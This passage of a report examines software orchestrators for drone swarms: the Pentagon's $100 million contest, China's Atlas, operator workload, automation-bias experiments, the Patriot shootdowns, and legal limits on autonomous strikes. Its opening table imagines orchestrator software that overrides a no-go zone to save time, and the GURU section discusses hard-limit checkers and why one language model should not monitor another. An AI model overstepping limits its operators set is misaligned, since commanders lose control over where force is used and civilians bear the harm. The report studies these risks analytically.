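| Step | Possible mistake | How a person could catch it |
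|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words | The software takes "report in ten minutes" to mean a first report, and sends one drone that needs 27 minutes for the whole coast | Read the software's restatement of the order before launch |
| Reading the map | The software puts the forbidden zone around the wrong bay | Compare the zone on the screen with the intended one |
| Dividing the work | The boat gets a stretch that is too shallow for it | Have someone who knows the boat look at the plan |
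| Checking the limits | The software treats the zone as a preference and crosses it to save time | Give the software impossible orders in training and see which limit it breaks |
| Instructing the robots | A height in feet reaches a drone that expects metres | Compare the drone's actual height with the plan |
| Reporting back | A stretch that nobody searched appears as clear | Check when and where each robot last reported |

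The automatic check can't detect that a no-go zone is in the wrong place. If the language model marks the wrong bay, the check will keep every robot out of that bay and let them enter the one the commander meant to close. The commander could reduce this risk by drawing the zone by hand and sending the drawing to the checking program without passing it through the language model.

Some orders contradict themselves. AI Spectrum India's fuller version of the coast search order also requires radio silence, which a robot would break by reporting by radio. A human crew would probably ask what the commander meant, or send one short message at the deadline. An orchestrator needs a rule for such cases, or it must also ask the commander.

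An operator might need 30 seconds to look over a map of the whole plan, whether the plan covers three robots or 30. Checking 30 routes at ten seconds each would take five minutes, half the time allowed for the search. The larger the fleet, the more the operator has to trust the parts of the plan that the map doesn't show.

### The Pentagon's $100 million competition

The main American project is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched it as a competition on 13 January 2026, together with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), up to $100 million is available, and the government expects to make several awards.

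The Autonomous Warfare Group continues Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that Replicator missed an important delivery goal in August 2025, but that the larger problem was that commanders couldn't spare a person for every drone. Earlier Navy projects had not solved this problem. One used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another flew drones in choreographed patterns.

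Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes the guidance for companies, and NextGenDefense lists further requirements. The software must:

- accept orders by voice or text, including common commands such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation;
- work with existing military vehicles after only minor changes to them;
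- stay within limits that the operator sets;
- keep working when jamming or terrain interrupts communications, and eventually without any connection to remote computers;
- show operators which robots they can really reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

The last requirement would matter in the coast search if the commander enlarged the forbidden zone after five minutes. The boat might receive the change while a jammed drone flew on under the old limits. If the screen showed the new zone as active for the whole fleet, the commander would believe the drone was staying out of it.

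A robot's silence is also ambiguous. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes an imagined mission with three underwater vehicles, one of which stops answering. Another vehicle reports that the silent one has engaged the target, and the watch officer orders a damage assessment. Without that report, the officer could not have told whether the silent vehicle had attacked, broken down or lost its link.

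Plain language also leaves gaps that a menu would not. Another sample order in the guidance has the robots hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order specifies when they should stop waiting but not what they should do next. The orchestrator also needs a definition of a threat, since a fishing boat might cross the line too.

### Five stages and a few known competitors

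Companies had 12 days to apply and, if selected, had to be ready for testing within ten days. The competition lasts six months and has five phases, according to The Decoder. The early phases involve only software, while the later ones use real vehicles and include "target-related awareness and sharing", according to DroneDJ (2026). The last covers "launch to termination", presumably a whole mission.

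A company that fails one stage can't enter the next, and one that passes can move directly to a contract for wider use. This lets the Pentagon drop weak products early. But companies could join only before the first stage, so a firm that developed better software in March couldn't enter.

DIU has not published a list of competitors with its announcements, and most of what is known about them comes from unnamed sources:

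- OpenAI works with two defence companies that the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets.
- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are also competing, according to Bloomberg, although Singh notes that Reuters could not verify this.
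- Google withdrew on 11 February, after the Pentagon had accepted its proposal. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
- Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

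OpenAI's reported role in translating orders matters because an order such as "report in ten minutes" can be given the wrong meaning at that step. The mission-planning software might then accept the wrong instruction because its format is correct.

### No results by November

On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that it had "advanced" the project. The department's account, published in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), names no winners and gives no test results. The department plans to publish the results when the contest ends. It had not done so ten months after the launch of the six-month contest, and it gave no reason or new date.

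The competition had reached live testing, however. Evaluators considered whether each product reduced the operator's workload and could connect different unmanned systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on unmanned systems, said in the announcement that the department and industry were building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but he did not say by how much.

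Strasiser is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the military's use of robots. The project should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which he and Owen West promised that "evidence will decide outcomes". The orchestrator results will be an early test of that promise. They will be useful only if they include how many orders the testers gave, how many the software misunderstood, how many robots took part and how many people helped.

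### What the demonstrations leave out

Scout AI, an American company, has demonstrated an orchestrator called Fury with one ground robot and several drones. Fury uses a model that turns camera images and text into instructions for the robots. Flaherty writes in *Swarm control* that Fury carried out an order in ordinary language on real machines without a script or manual help. NextGenDefense adds that Fury checks the plan before it assigns roles, then follows progress and changes tasks as needed.

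Fury therefore covers most of the steps in the coast search, but one successful run does not show how reliable it is. Software that fails one time in five would still usually succeed in a single demonstration. If an orchestrator carries out 30 varied orders without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the company would need about 300 orders without a mistake.

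Errors also add up within an order. The fuller coast search has five parts: the coastline, priority for fast-moving vessels, radio silence, the forbidden zone and the deadline. If the software gets each part right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right only about 90% of the time. A unit that gives 20 such orders a day would have to catch about two that the software got wrong.

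Video can also hide how much a person contributed. On 8 January 2026, the Pentagon tested a leader drone and three attack drones against three simulated tanks in an experiment called Swarm Forge. Breaking Defense reports that the narrator of the official video said the leader drone had identified what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told the publication that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

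In a DARPA test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October, an operator received a tip and satellite images, then sent four ground robots to search an area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, one robot scouted ahead while three waited, and software handled all the movement and detection, although a person had to approve any shot. In the US Army's 2020 trial, four robotic combat vehicles would have needed eight operators. DARPA planned another test, this time with serving soldiers, for December. But the robots at Fort Knox were all ground vehicles working together on one task, which is easier than coordinating drones and boats from different makers.

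In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit the damage from misunderstandings. They work for MSBAI, which developed the GURU system to automate engineering and operations. The system's language model translates what a person wants into a fixed format but makes no important decisions. A separate program checks each important action against hard limits and can block it, however useful it might be. In the coast search, such a program would block the shortcut through the zone even if it saved ten minutes.

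Grosvenor and colleagues also warn against having one language model check another, because both may have learned from similar data and share the same blind spots. Even in the easier setting of operating ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data, improvements raised GURU's success rate from 55% to only 75%. The researchers report that GURU can also coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but their strongest measurements concern engineering simulations and objects in space, not military orders.

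### China's Atlas and the claim of 200 drones

On 25 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone system called Atlas that one person can supposedly control. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 at once.

In the footage, three similar-looking targets stand in a strike zone, and drones in flight lock on to targets and hit them. CCTV claims that Atlas coordinated the reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle among the targets by itself and launched drones at it. A random guess would be right one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence that the software can recognise a command vehicle. The footage also doesn't show whether a person helped or how many earlier attempts failed.

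SlashGear points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-linked experts, and that nobody has independently verified its capabilities. The unverified claims include the figure of 96 drones and the drones' ability to share information, keep formation and adjust to the wind by themselves.

The figure of one person for 96 drones also leaves out most of the crew. If the two launchers, the command vehicle and the support vehicle each carried three people, like the vehicles in Bronk and Watling's hypothetical platoon, Atlas would need 12 people for 96 drones, or one for every eight. That would still be very few people per drone, but 12 times as many as in CCTV's comparison.

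A larger claim, that one Chinese soldier can control 200 drones, has no independent confirmation either. With equipment like Atlas, 200 drones would require five launch vehicles and three command vehicles, so one soldier would have to direct all three command vehicles or use a different system. The number is not absurd, since Northrop Grumman says that one person controlled 174 robots during OFFSET, mostly by giving orders to groups. The claim would be much more significant if the soldier could also redirect individual drones while the enemy was jamming them.

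Atlas apparently addresses an easier problem than the Pentagon's orchestrator. Atlas's designers can build the drones, launchers and software to fit together, whereas the orchestrator has to work with vehicles that weren't designed to work together.

### Britain's promise of swarms

Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms", but that phrase doesn't commit the government to any particular number of drones or operators. In a RUSI commentary, Robert Tollast argues that Britain could benefit well before it has swarms that react to new situations by themselves. One operator or ground control team could use a planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones on long-range strikes. This is simpler than the coast search by voice because people can prepare and check the routes before launch.

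Tollast thinks the main obstacle is reluctance to buy drones. Officials fear the drones will soon be out of date, but he expects current onboard computers to remain useful for years if the army keeps updating the software. So he wants Britain to choose some platforms now and let troops train with them. A new body, Task Force RAID, will examine autonomous systems, among other subjects.

His argument also applies to orchestrators. If 300 of the British Army's drone operators could each direct ten drones, they could fly 3,000 at once, but only if the army had that many drones and enough people to arm, launch and repair them.

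## Does one person directing many robots still control their use of force?

One person can direct many armed robots and still control each use of force if decisions are rare, or if limits set beforehand remain valid until the attack is over. When decisions are needed faster than the person can check them, the person may still approve every attack but has little influence on what the robots hit.

### Twelve drones and 45 seconds

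In a hypothetical case, one operator directs twelve drones, and each sends a strike request every four minutes. Three requests arrive each minute, so the operator has 20 seconds for each. A proper check takes 45 seconds, because the operator has to study the picture, rule out friendly troops and look for civilians nearby. Five checks fit into four minutes, so one person can handle at most five drones, even if the requests arrive evenly spaced and the operator never rests.

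The operator could cut each check to 20 seconds by leaving out more than half of it. Otherwise, there are four options.

The drones can wait for the operator, who keeps control of the strikes because each one still gets a full check. But if each drone makes its next request four minutes after its last answer, it will eventually wait about five minutes for every answer. A lorry moving at 30 km/h covers 2.5 km in that time, so the operator loses many of the targets.

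The operator can approve strikes in batches. With three targets in each batch, twelve requests need four approvals, which take three minutes. But that leaves the operator only 15 seconds for each target. And if the software identifies each target correctly 95% of the time, it gets all three in a batch right only about 86% of the time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany fighter pilots, warns that a pilot in a hurry could overlook a civilian aircraft in a list of targets. In a looser version of batch approval, the person never sees the list. Forces News describes swarms in which a human approves the strike and the drones of the first wave then find their own targets.

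The army can add operators. Twelve drones create nine minutes of checking every four minutes, which is enough work for 2.25 people, so the army needs three operators. Each strike then gets a full check without a long wait, but the ratio falls from twelve drones per operator to four.

Finally, the drones can attack unless the operator objects. An operator who still takes 45 seconds per check can examine 16 of the 36 requests that arrive in 12 minutes. The drones carry out the other 20 strikes without anyone checking them, although the operator formally has a veto over all 36.

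Headquarters can face the same problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps identify targets. With it, 20 people reportedly matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. If the software finds targets faster and the number of people approving them stays the same, each person has less time per target.

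### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even an operator with enough time may accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with a university education, taken from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had analysed. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, some of it wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst.

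In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to be out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, according to estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

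The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the civilians took the test three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than guessing. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores.

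Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that certified poor software would therefore mislead the people who take certification into account.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected for all trials with AI advice if 236 people each answered five easy rounds and four of the nine conditions included advice. If agreements were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer counted as rejecting advice.

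People did much worse when they could no longer check the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

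| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit specialists. But the contrast with the West Point experiment is useful. A pilot who has flown one drone to its target has watched the surroundings on the way, whereas an operator who switches to the seventh of twelve video feeds when a request appears has little to go on except the current picture and the software's label. Replaying the previous 30 seconds of video would help, but it would use up most of the time for the check.

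Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, a method that reduced excessive trust in a study about planning healthy meals. If this added ten seconds to each check in the twelve-drone example, one operator could serve four drones instead of five.

Replacing the machine with a human adviser may not help. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary wartime choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When these 30 cadets then received the opposite advice, 28 changed their choice again. No group went without advice, so some cadets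 may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again.

Experts doing their normal work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies that tested experts this way found only weak signs of bias. Many of the remaining studies used paid online participants who had no stake in the result. This is encouraging for trained operators, but even an expert can't finish a 45-second check in 20 seconds.

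### Long watches and rare mistakes

The experiments with aircraft and pictures took a few minutes, while a real watch can last for hours. Over time, people usually notice fewer of the signals they are looking for and react more slowly, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* lists low alertness among the main reasons for armed drones' high accident rate. It also cites studies that attribute almost 20% of these drones' accidents to bad decisions, with causes such as heavy workload and a poor grasp of the situation. Those figures cover accidents in general, not attacks on the wrong target.

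More accurate software makes the operator's work more monotonous. If 99% of requests are correct and three arrive each minute, the operator sees a wrong one about every 33 minutes, after approving roughly a hundred correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

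Better software can still reduce the number of wrong strikes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 strike requests are wrong and an alert operator stops 80 of them, so 20 wrong strikes go ahead. If better software makes only ten wrong requests per 1,000 but a bored operator stops just three of them, seven wrong strikes go ahead. Fewer people die by mistake, so an army that judges the system only by its mistakes would consider this progress. But the operator now misses most of the errors and could no longer be relied on if the enemy found a way to deceive the software.

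Shorter shifts may help operators stay alert. Oleg Fedoryshyn of the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid says in TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'* that operators can watch an area for 24 hours from 50 km away because colleagues can take over. Commanders could also insert known false targets during training and measure how many operators reject after one hour and after four.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

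During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against enemy missiles and two against these aircraft.

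In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The aircraft was apparently the F-16 that a Patriot battery had locked on to two days after the loss of the Tornado, according to SpaceNews.

Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights, yet they made up 18% of the American Patriot engagements. When nearly everything in view is friendly, mistakes can make up a large share of the shots even if the error rate is very low, as with the false alarms among civilian vehicles described earlier.

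The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to check each target, but Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. The Board also blamed poor equipment for recognising friendly aircraft and weak data links between air-defence units. Even a more sceptical crew might therefore have lacked the information to correct the software.

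Hawley describes how the crews came to trust the software so much. Tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not cover it in training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users adopted a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Over about 25 years, as developers added more automation, the crews' job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training did not change.

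Hawley warns against putting too much blame on crews who did what the Army had taught them. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding also looks beyond the crews, to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Hawley's later CNAS study, *Patriot Wars*, calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. These explanations are compatible, since crews are more likely to trust faulty software if nobody tells them about its faults.

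After the shootdowns, commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, and Hawley also wanted more expert crews. Both measures make sense, but similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

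Each Patriot battery had a crew, so its problem was not a shortage of operators. Assigning few robots to each person therefore doesn't guarantee control if that person can't tell when the software is wrong.

### Are operators with one drone more careful?

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Ding cites the same case as an example of flawed software development, so the crew's judgement may be only part of the explanation.

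An FPV pilot is under stress and, in the last few seconds of the flight, has to fly the drone, cope with a failing picture and judge the target. If software does the flying, the pilot can spend those seconds looking at the target. A supervisor with several drones can also compare views. One camera may show only the roof of a lorry, while another shows a red cross on its side.

This argument has some support. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* tested grouping drones into teams, which let people manage each team's behaviour instead of every aircraft, but found that participants had a harder time with more than six drones. In *Roboleader*, software helped people plan routes for ground robots. With eight robots, they detected significantly fewer targets and understood the situation less well than with four. More cameras therefore give an operator a wider view only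 if the operator has time to look at the pictures.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whether supervisors directing many drones strike the wrong target more or less often than pilots flying one. An army could make this comparison in exercises by giving both groups the same mix of enemy vehicles, friendly vehicles and civilians. It would have to count mistaken strikes per target as well as per operator, because a supervisor who handles five times as many targets could make more mistakes in total but fewer per target.

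### When a machine stands between the person and the weapon

So far, the operator has approved a target and the drone has attacked it. If another machine relays the order, the operator can make the right decision and still lose control of the result.

An orchestrator may change the order while translating it. In the coast search, it could close the wrong bay, and in an attack it might mark an area that includes houses the commander meant to exclude. This is hard to notice after launch because the drones follow their instructions exactly and all report that they are inside the permitted area.

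A robot may also pass its task to another robot that the operator did not choose. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, told Defense One in 2025 that his company's drones can exchange targets and choose a suitable payload. Suppose an operator approves a strike with a 1 kg charge on a vehicle 50 metres from an occupied house. The enemy shoots down that drone, and another with a 10 kg bomb takes over. The operator approved the target but never judged the danger that the larger bomb posed to the house. To keep control, the operator could set a maximum charge when approving the strike, or the software could require new approval whenever the weapon changes.

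Whether a group of drones attacks also depends on how they combine their judgements. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that engineers and commanders choose the method long before the flight. They might let the group attack only when every drone's own conditions are met, or have one drone lead and the others follow. If each of three drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank, a group that follows one leader will make this mistake one time in ten. If all three have to agree and their errors are independent, the group will make it one time in 1,000. But drones with the same software and similar cameras tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to one in ten.

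Oktenli adds that if the design never required a human decision, a commander can't later point to one. He wants records that investigators can trust, showing when the drones' sensors disagreed and what led to the attack. But such records can't prove that the sensors were right, and they may look orderly even if an enemy has spent weeks feeding the drones false information.

The operator may also be unable to recall an order. Suppose a bus stops beside an approved target while a drone is on its way to attack. Over a direct link that works 90% of the time, the operator's order to stop has a 90% chance of getting through. If the order has to pass through two other robots, over three links that each work 90% of the time, the chance falls to 73%. In an attack by ten drones, some may receive the order while others continue.

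One solution is to let approvals expire, so that a drone breaks off its attack unless it receives a new confirmation shortly before the strike. This protects the people on the bus, but it also lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. Many commanders would be reluctant to accept this rule, since armies want autonomous drones largely because they can keep working when the link is jammed.

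According to Kryzhanivska, Kupriienko says that an operator can step in if something goes wrong with a single drone, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". He concludes that developers have to prepare the system beforehand for lost communications, navigation errors and faulty payloads.

### Can control move to the order itself?

If people can't step in during the attack, they can still set limits before it. Kupriienko describes ten drones that search a designated area, or "kill box", for tanks and electronic-warfare systems and strike what they find. He says the drones follow priorities that people set and do not decide for themselves what to do.

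Checking an area beforehand, instead of each request, would solve the problem of approval times. Twelve drones that each make a request every four minutes would make 90 requests in half an hour, and one operator would need more than an hour to check them. Checking a single area might take 15 minutes, and the number of drones would make little difference. But the person would have to judge whether the area will stay free of civilians, rather than whether a particular object is a tank.

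The table applies three limits to an invented order for a square of 2 km by 2 km.

| Limit | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Place: only inside the square | Attacks on a nearby village | A drone misjudges its position |
| Time: only for the next 30 minutes | Attacks based on an outdated check | Civilians arrive within the 30 minutes |
| Target: only tanks and jamming vehicles | Attacks on cars and people | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |

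The geographic limit depends on accurate navigation. If jamming can put a drone 300 metres off course, the commander has to keep a 300-metre margin inside every edge of the permitted area. This reduces a square of 2 km by 2 km to 1.4 km by 1.4 km, about half the original area.

A short time limit can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose an average of one civilian vehicle an hour enters the area, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is about 39% within 30 minutes, but about 8% within five minutes. The commander could divide the mission into short periods and recheck the area before each one. This again requires a working link, or at least a drone that stops when its time runs out.

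The limits also protect people better together than separately. If a civilian car enters the square, the drones should still ignore it because it is not a tank. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, no civilian dies as long as the square is empty of civilians. A civilian dies only if both limits fail at once, which is much less likely in open country than in a town.

Kupriienko compares the kill box to firing artillery such as the Grad rocket launcher, where the person who assigns the task must also make sure no civilians are in the area. The comparison is partly convincing, because a rocket can't be called back either, and a Grad salvo scatters over a wide area while a drone aims at one object. But artillery crews know roughly where and when their rockets will land, whereas a commander who sends drones to search for half an hour doesn't know exactly where or when each strike will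 happen.

Whoever sets limits on place, time and target also can't anticipate everything people will do. When Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025, the people operating the robots could accept the surrender. A drone sent to attack tanks may not detect that the crew has climbed out with raised hands, because the tank still matches its target.

Setting limits beforehand therefore gives a person real control when robots operate briefly in a small, well-observed area, against targets that few other things resemble. It gives much less control over drones that spend hours looking for ordinary vehicles near a town.

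### Who decides, and who is responsible?

Swarmer's public statements differ on who decides on a strike. In Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, the company's position was that a person makes the final decision to strike, and Kupriienko said that a person should be responsible for key decisions. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* also reports Swarmer's assurance that humans approve strikes. But according to Firstpost, Kupriienko told The Wall Street Journal that the operator sets the target and "the drones do the rest".

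In the night attack that Cherevko describes, a person approved the strike before the drones had identified what they would hit. This is weaker control than approving a target on the screen, and Swarmer's assurance doesn't distinguish between the two.

Kupriienko says that his software should free the operator from constant steering without removing responsibility. The person who assigns the kill box remains responsible for making sure that it contains no civilians. This position suits a company that sells the software, because it puts the main responsibility on the customer. His example doesn't cover what happens if the person checks the area properly and a drone then flies out of it. In that case, the cause could lie with the developers, the people who tested the software or the commander who chose to use it.

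He does accept that developers have work to do. Swarmer borrows testing methods from self-driving cars. It aims to reduce the error rate and to trace every error to its cause so that it doesn't happen again. Tracing errors is difficult with FPV drones because they destroy themselves and any records on board. They would have to transmit the records before impact, and the jamming that made autonomy necessary may prevent that.

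Zinkevych, the robot commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade, sets a stricter rule. "The final decision must always be made by a human," he says in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine developing game-changing alternative to infantry in war against Russia, CNN reports* (2026). He doubts that AI can reliably tell friend from foe. His rule adds little work while every ground robot has its own driver. If it means a person has to examine each target, the operator in the example can direct five drones instead of twelve.

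A unit could apply Zinkevych's rule only where the danger to civilians and friendly troops is greatest. If ten of the twelve drones searched an evacuated area under strict limits and two searched a village, the operator would have to check only the requests from the two at the village. That would take 90 seconds in every four minutes, leaving time to watch for people returning to the evacuated area.

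## Does any law limit how many weapons one person may direct?

No published military rule seems to set a maximum number of weapons one person may direct. The law of armed conflict limits the number indirectly, because people who plan an attack must take all feasible steps to protect civilians, and an operator with too many drones can't take those steps.

### One small drone per civilian pilot

In American civil law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars anyone from steering, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. The limit still applies when software does the steering, because it also covers the "remote pilot in command", the person responsible for the flight. The preceding rule requires the crew to watch for collisions and follow the drone by eye, which is hard to do with two drones in different parts of the sky.

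A pilot may fly several drones at once with a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a technical report on the FAA's website. But eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) limits these rules to civil drones within the United States, so they don't restrict a soldier with twelve attack drones.

A military limit on how many drones one person may direct would be hard to enforce. After an attack by twelve drones, investigators can count the wrecks but can't tell from them whether one operator or twelve directed the attack. A fixed limit would also suit some missions badly. One person may be able to direct five cargo drones safely over friendly territory, while a single armed drone above a crowded market may need two people to watch it.

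### One order, ten targets

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons too, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. It imposes three main duties on attackers:

- **Distinction:** they may aim at combatants and military objects, but not at civilians who take no part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
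- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The most detailed wording of the legal duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding. The planning duties fall on people, so a commander can't hand them over to an orchestrator.

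When one order launches many engagements, whether the harm is proportionate can depend on whether the whole order or each engagement counts as the attack. Suppose a commander sends ten drones against ten vehicles. Nine are in empty fields, and the tenth, a fuel lorry, is beside a house with five civilians inside. The strike on the lorry is expected to harm all five, but averaged over the whole order, the expected harm is half a civilian per vehicle, which the commander might consider proportionate.

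Britain and several other states declared when ratifying the protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Even on that reading, the commander would probably have to spare the lorry, because sparing it is a feasible precaution that protects five people with little loss of military advantage.

The protocol also forbids bombarding a whole village to hit three guns in different parts of it. A kill box around the village is not necessarily equivalent, since each drone aims at one object, but the result could be similar if the drones can't reliably tell a gun from a tractor.

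"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. In the earlier example, an operator with twelve drones had time to properly check requests from only five. The operator could argue that fully checking every target was not feasible, but whoever planned the mission could have launched five drones or assigned more operators. An army that has no more operators can still launch fewer drones, unless doing so would expose its troops to an assault. The planner's duty therefore limits how many weapons one person may direct, but the limit changes with the mission and nobody can look it up beforehand.

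The duty to call off an attack is weaker when robots are out of contact. It applies once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, which may never happen if nobody is watching the drone's camera. A commander who expects to lose the link therefore has a stronger reason to check the area before launch.

### Do two approved robots need a new review?

Additional Protocol I also requires states to determine whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results, so outsiders rarely know what a review covered.

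Linking two robots can create a weapon that neither robot's review covered. Suppose an army has approved an unarmed scout drone and a bomber that attacks only targets a person has selected. A software update then lets the scout select targets and send them to the bomber. The aircraft are physically unchanged, but together they now select and attack targets without a person.

The protocol covers new methods as well as new weapons, so this pair probably needs a new legal review. A carrier robot that only drives the bomber closer to the front changes much less, though a reviewer might still want to check what happens when the carrier loses its link.

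The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* makes the case less clear because it excludes unarmed platforms, so the scout, taken alone, falls outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as one weapon system, which would include the scout and any orchestrator between the two aircraft. Just Security also warns that definitions centred on a single weapon may not fit networks of linked machines.

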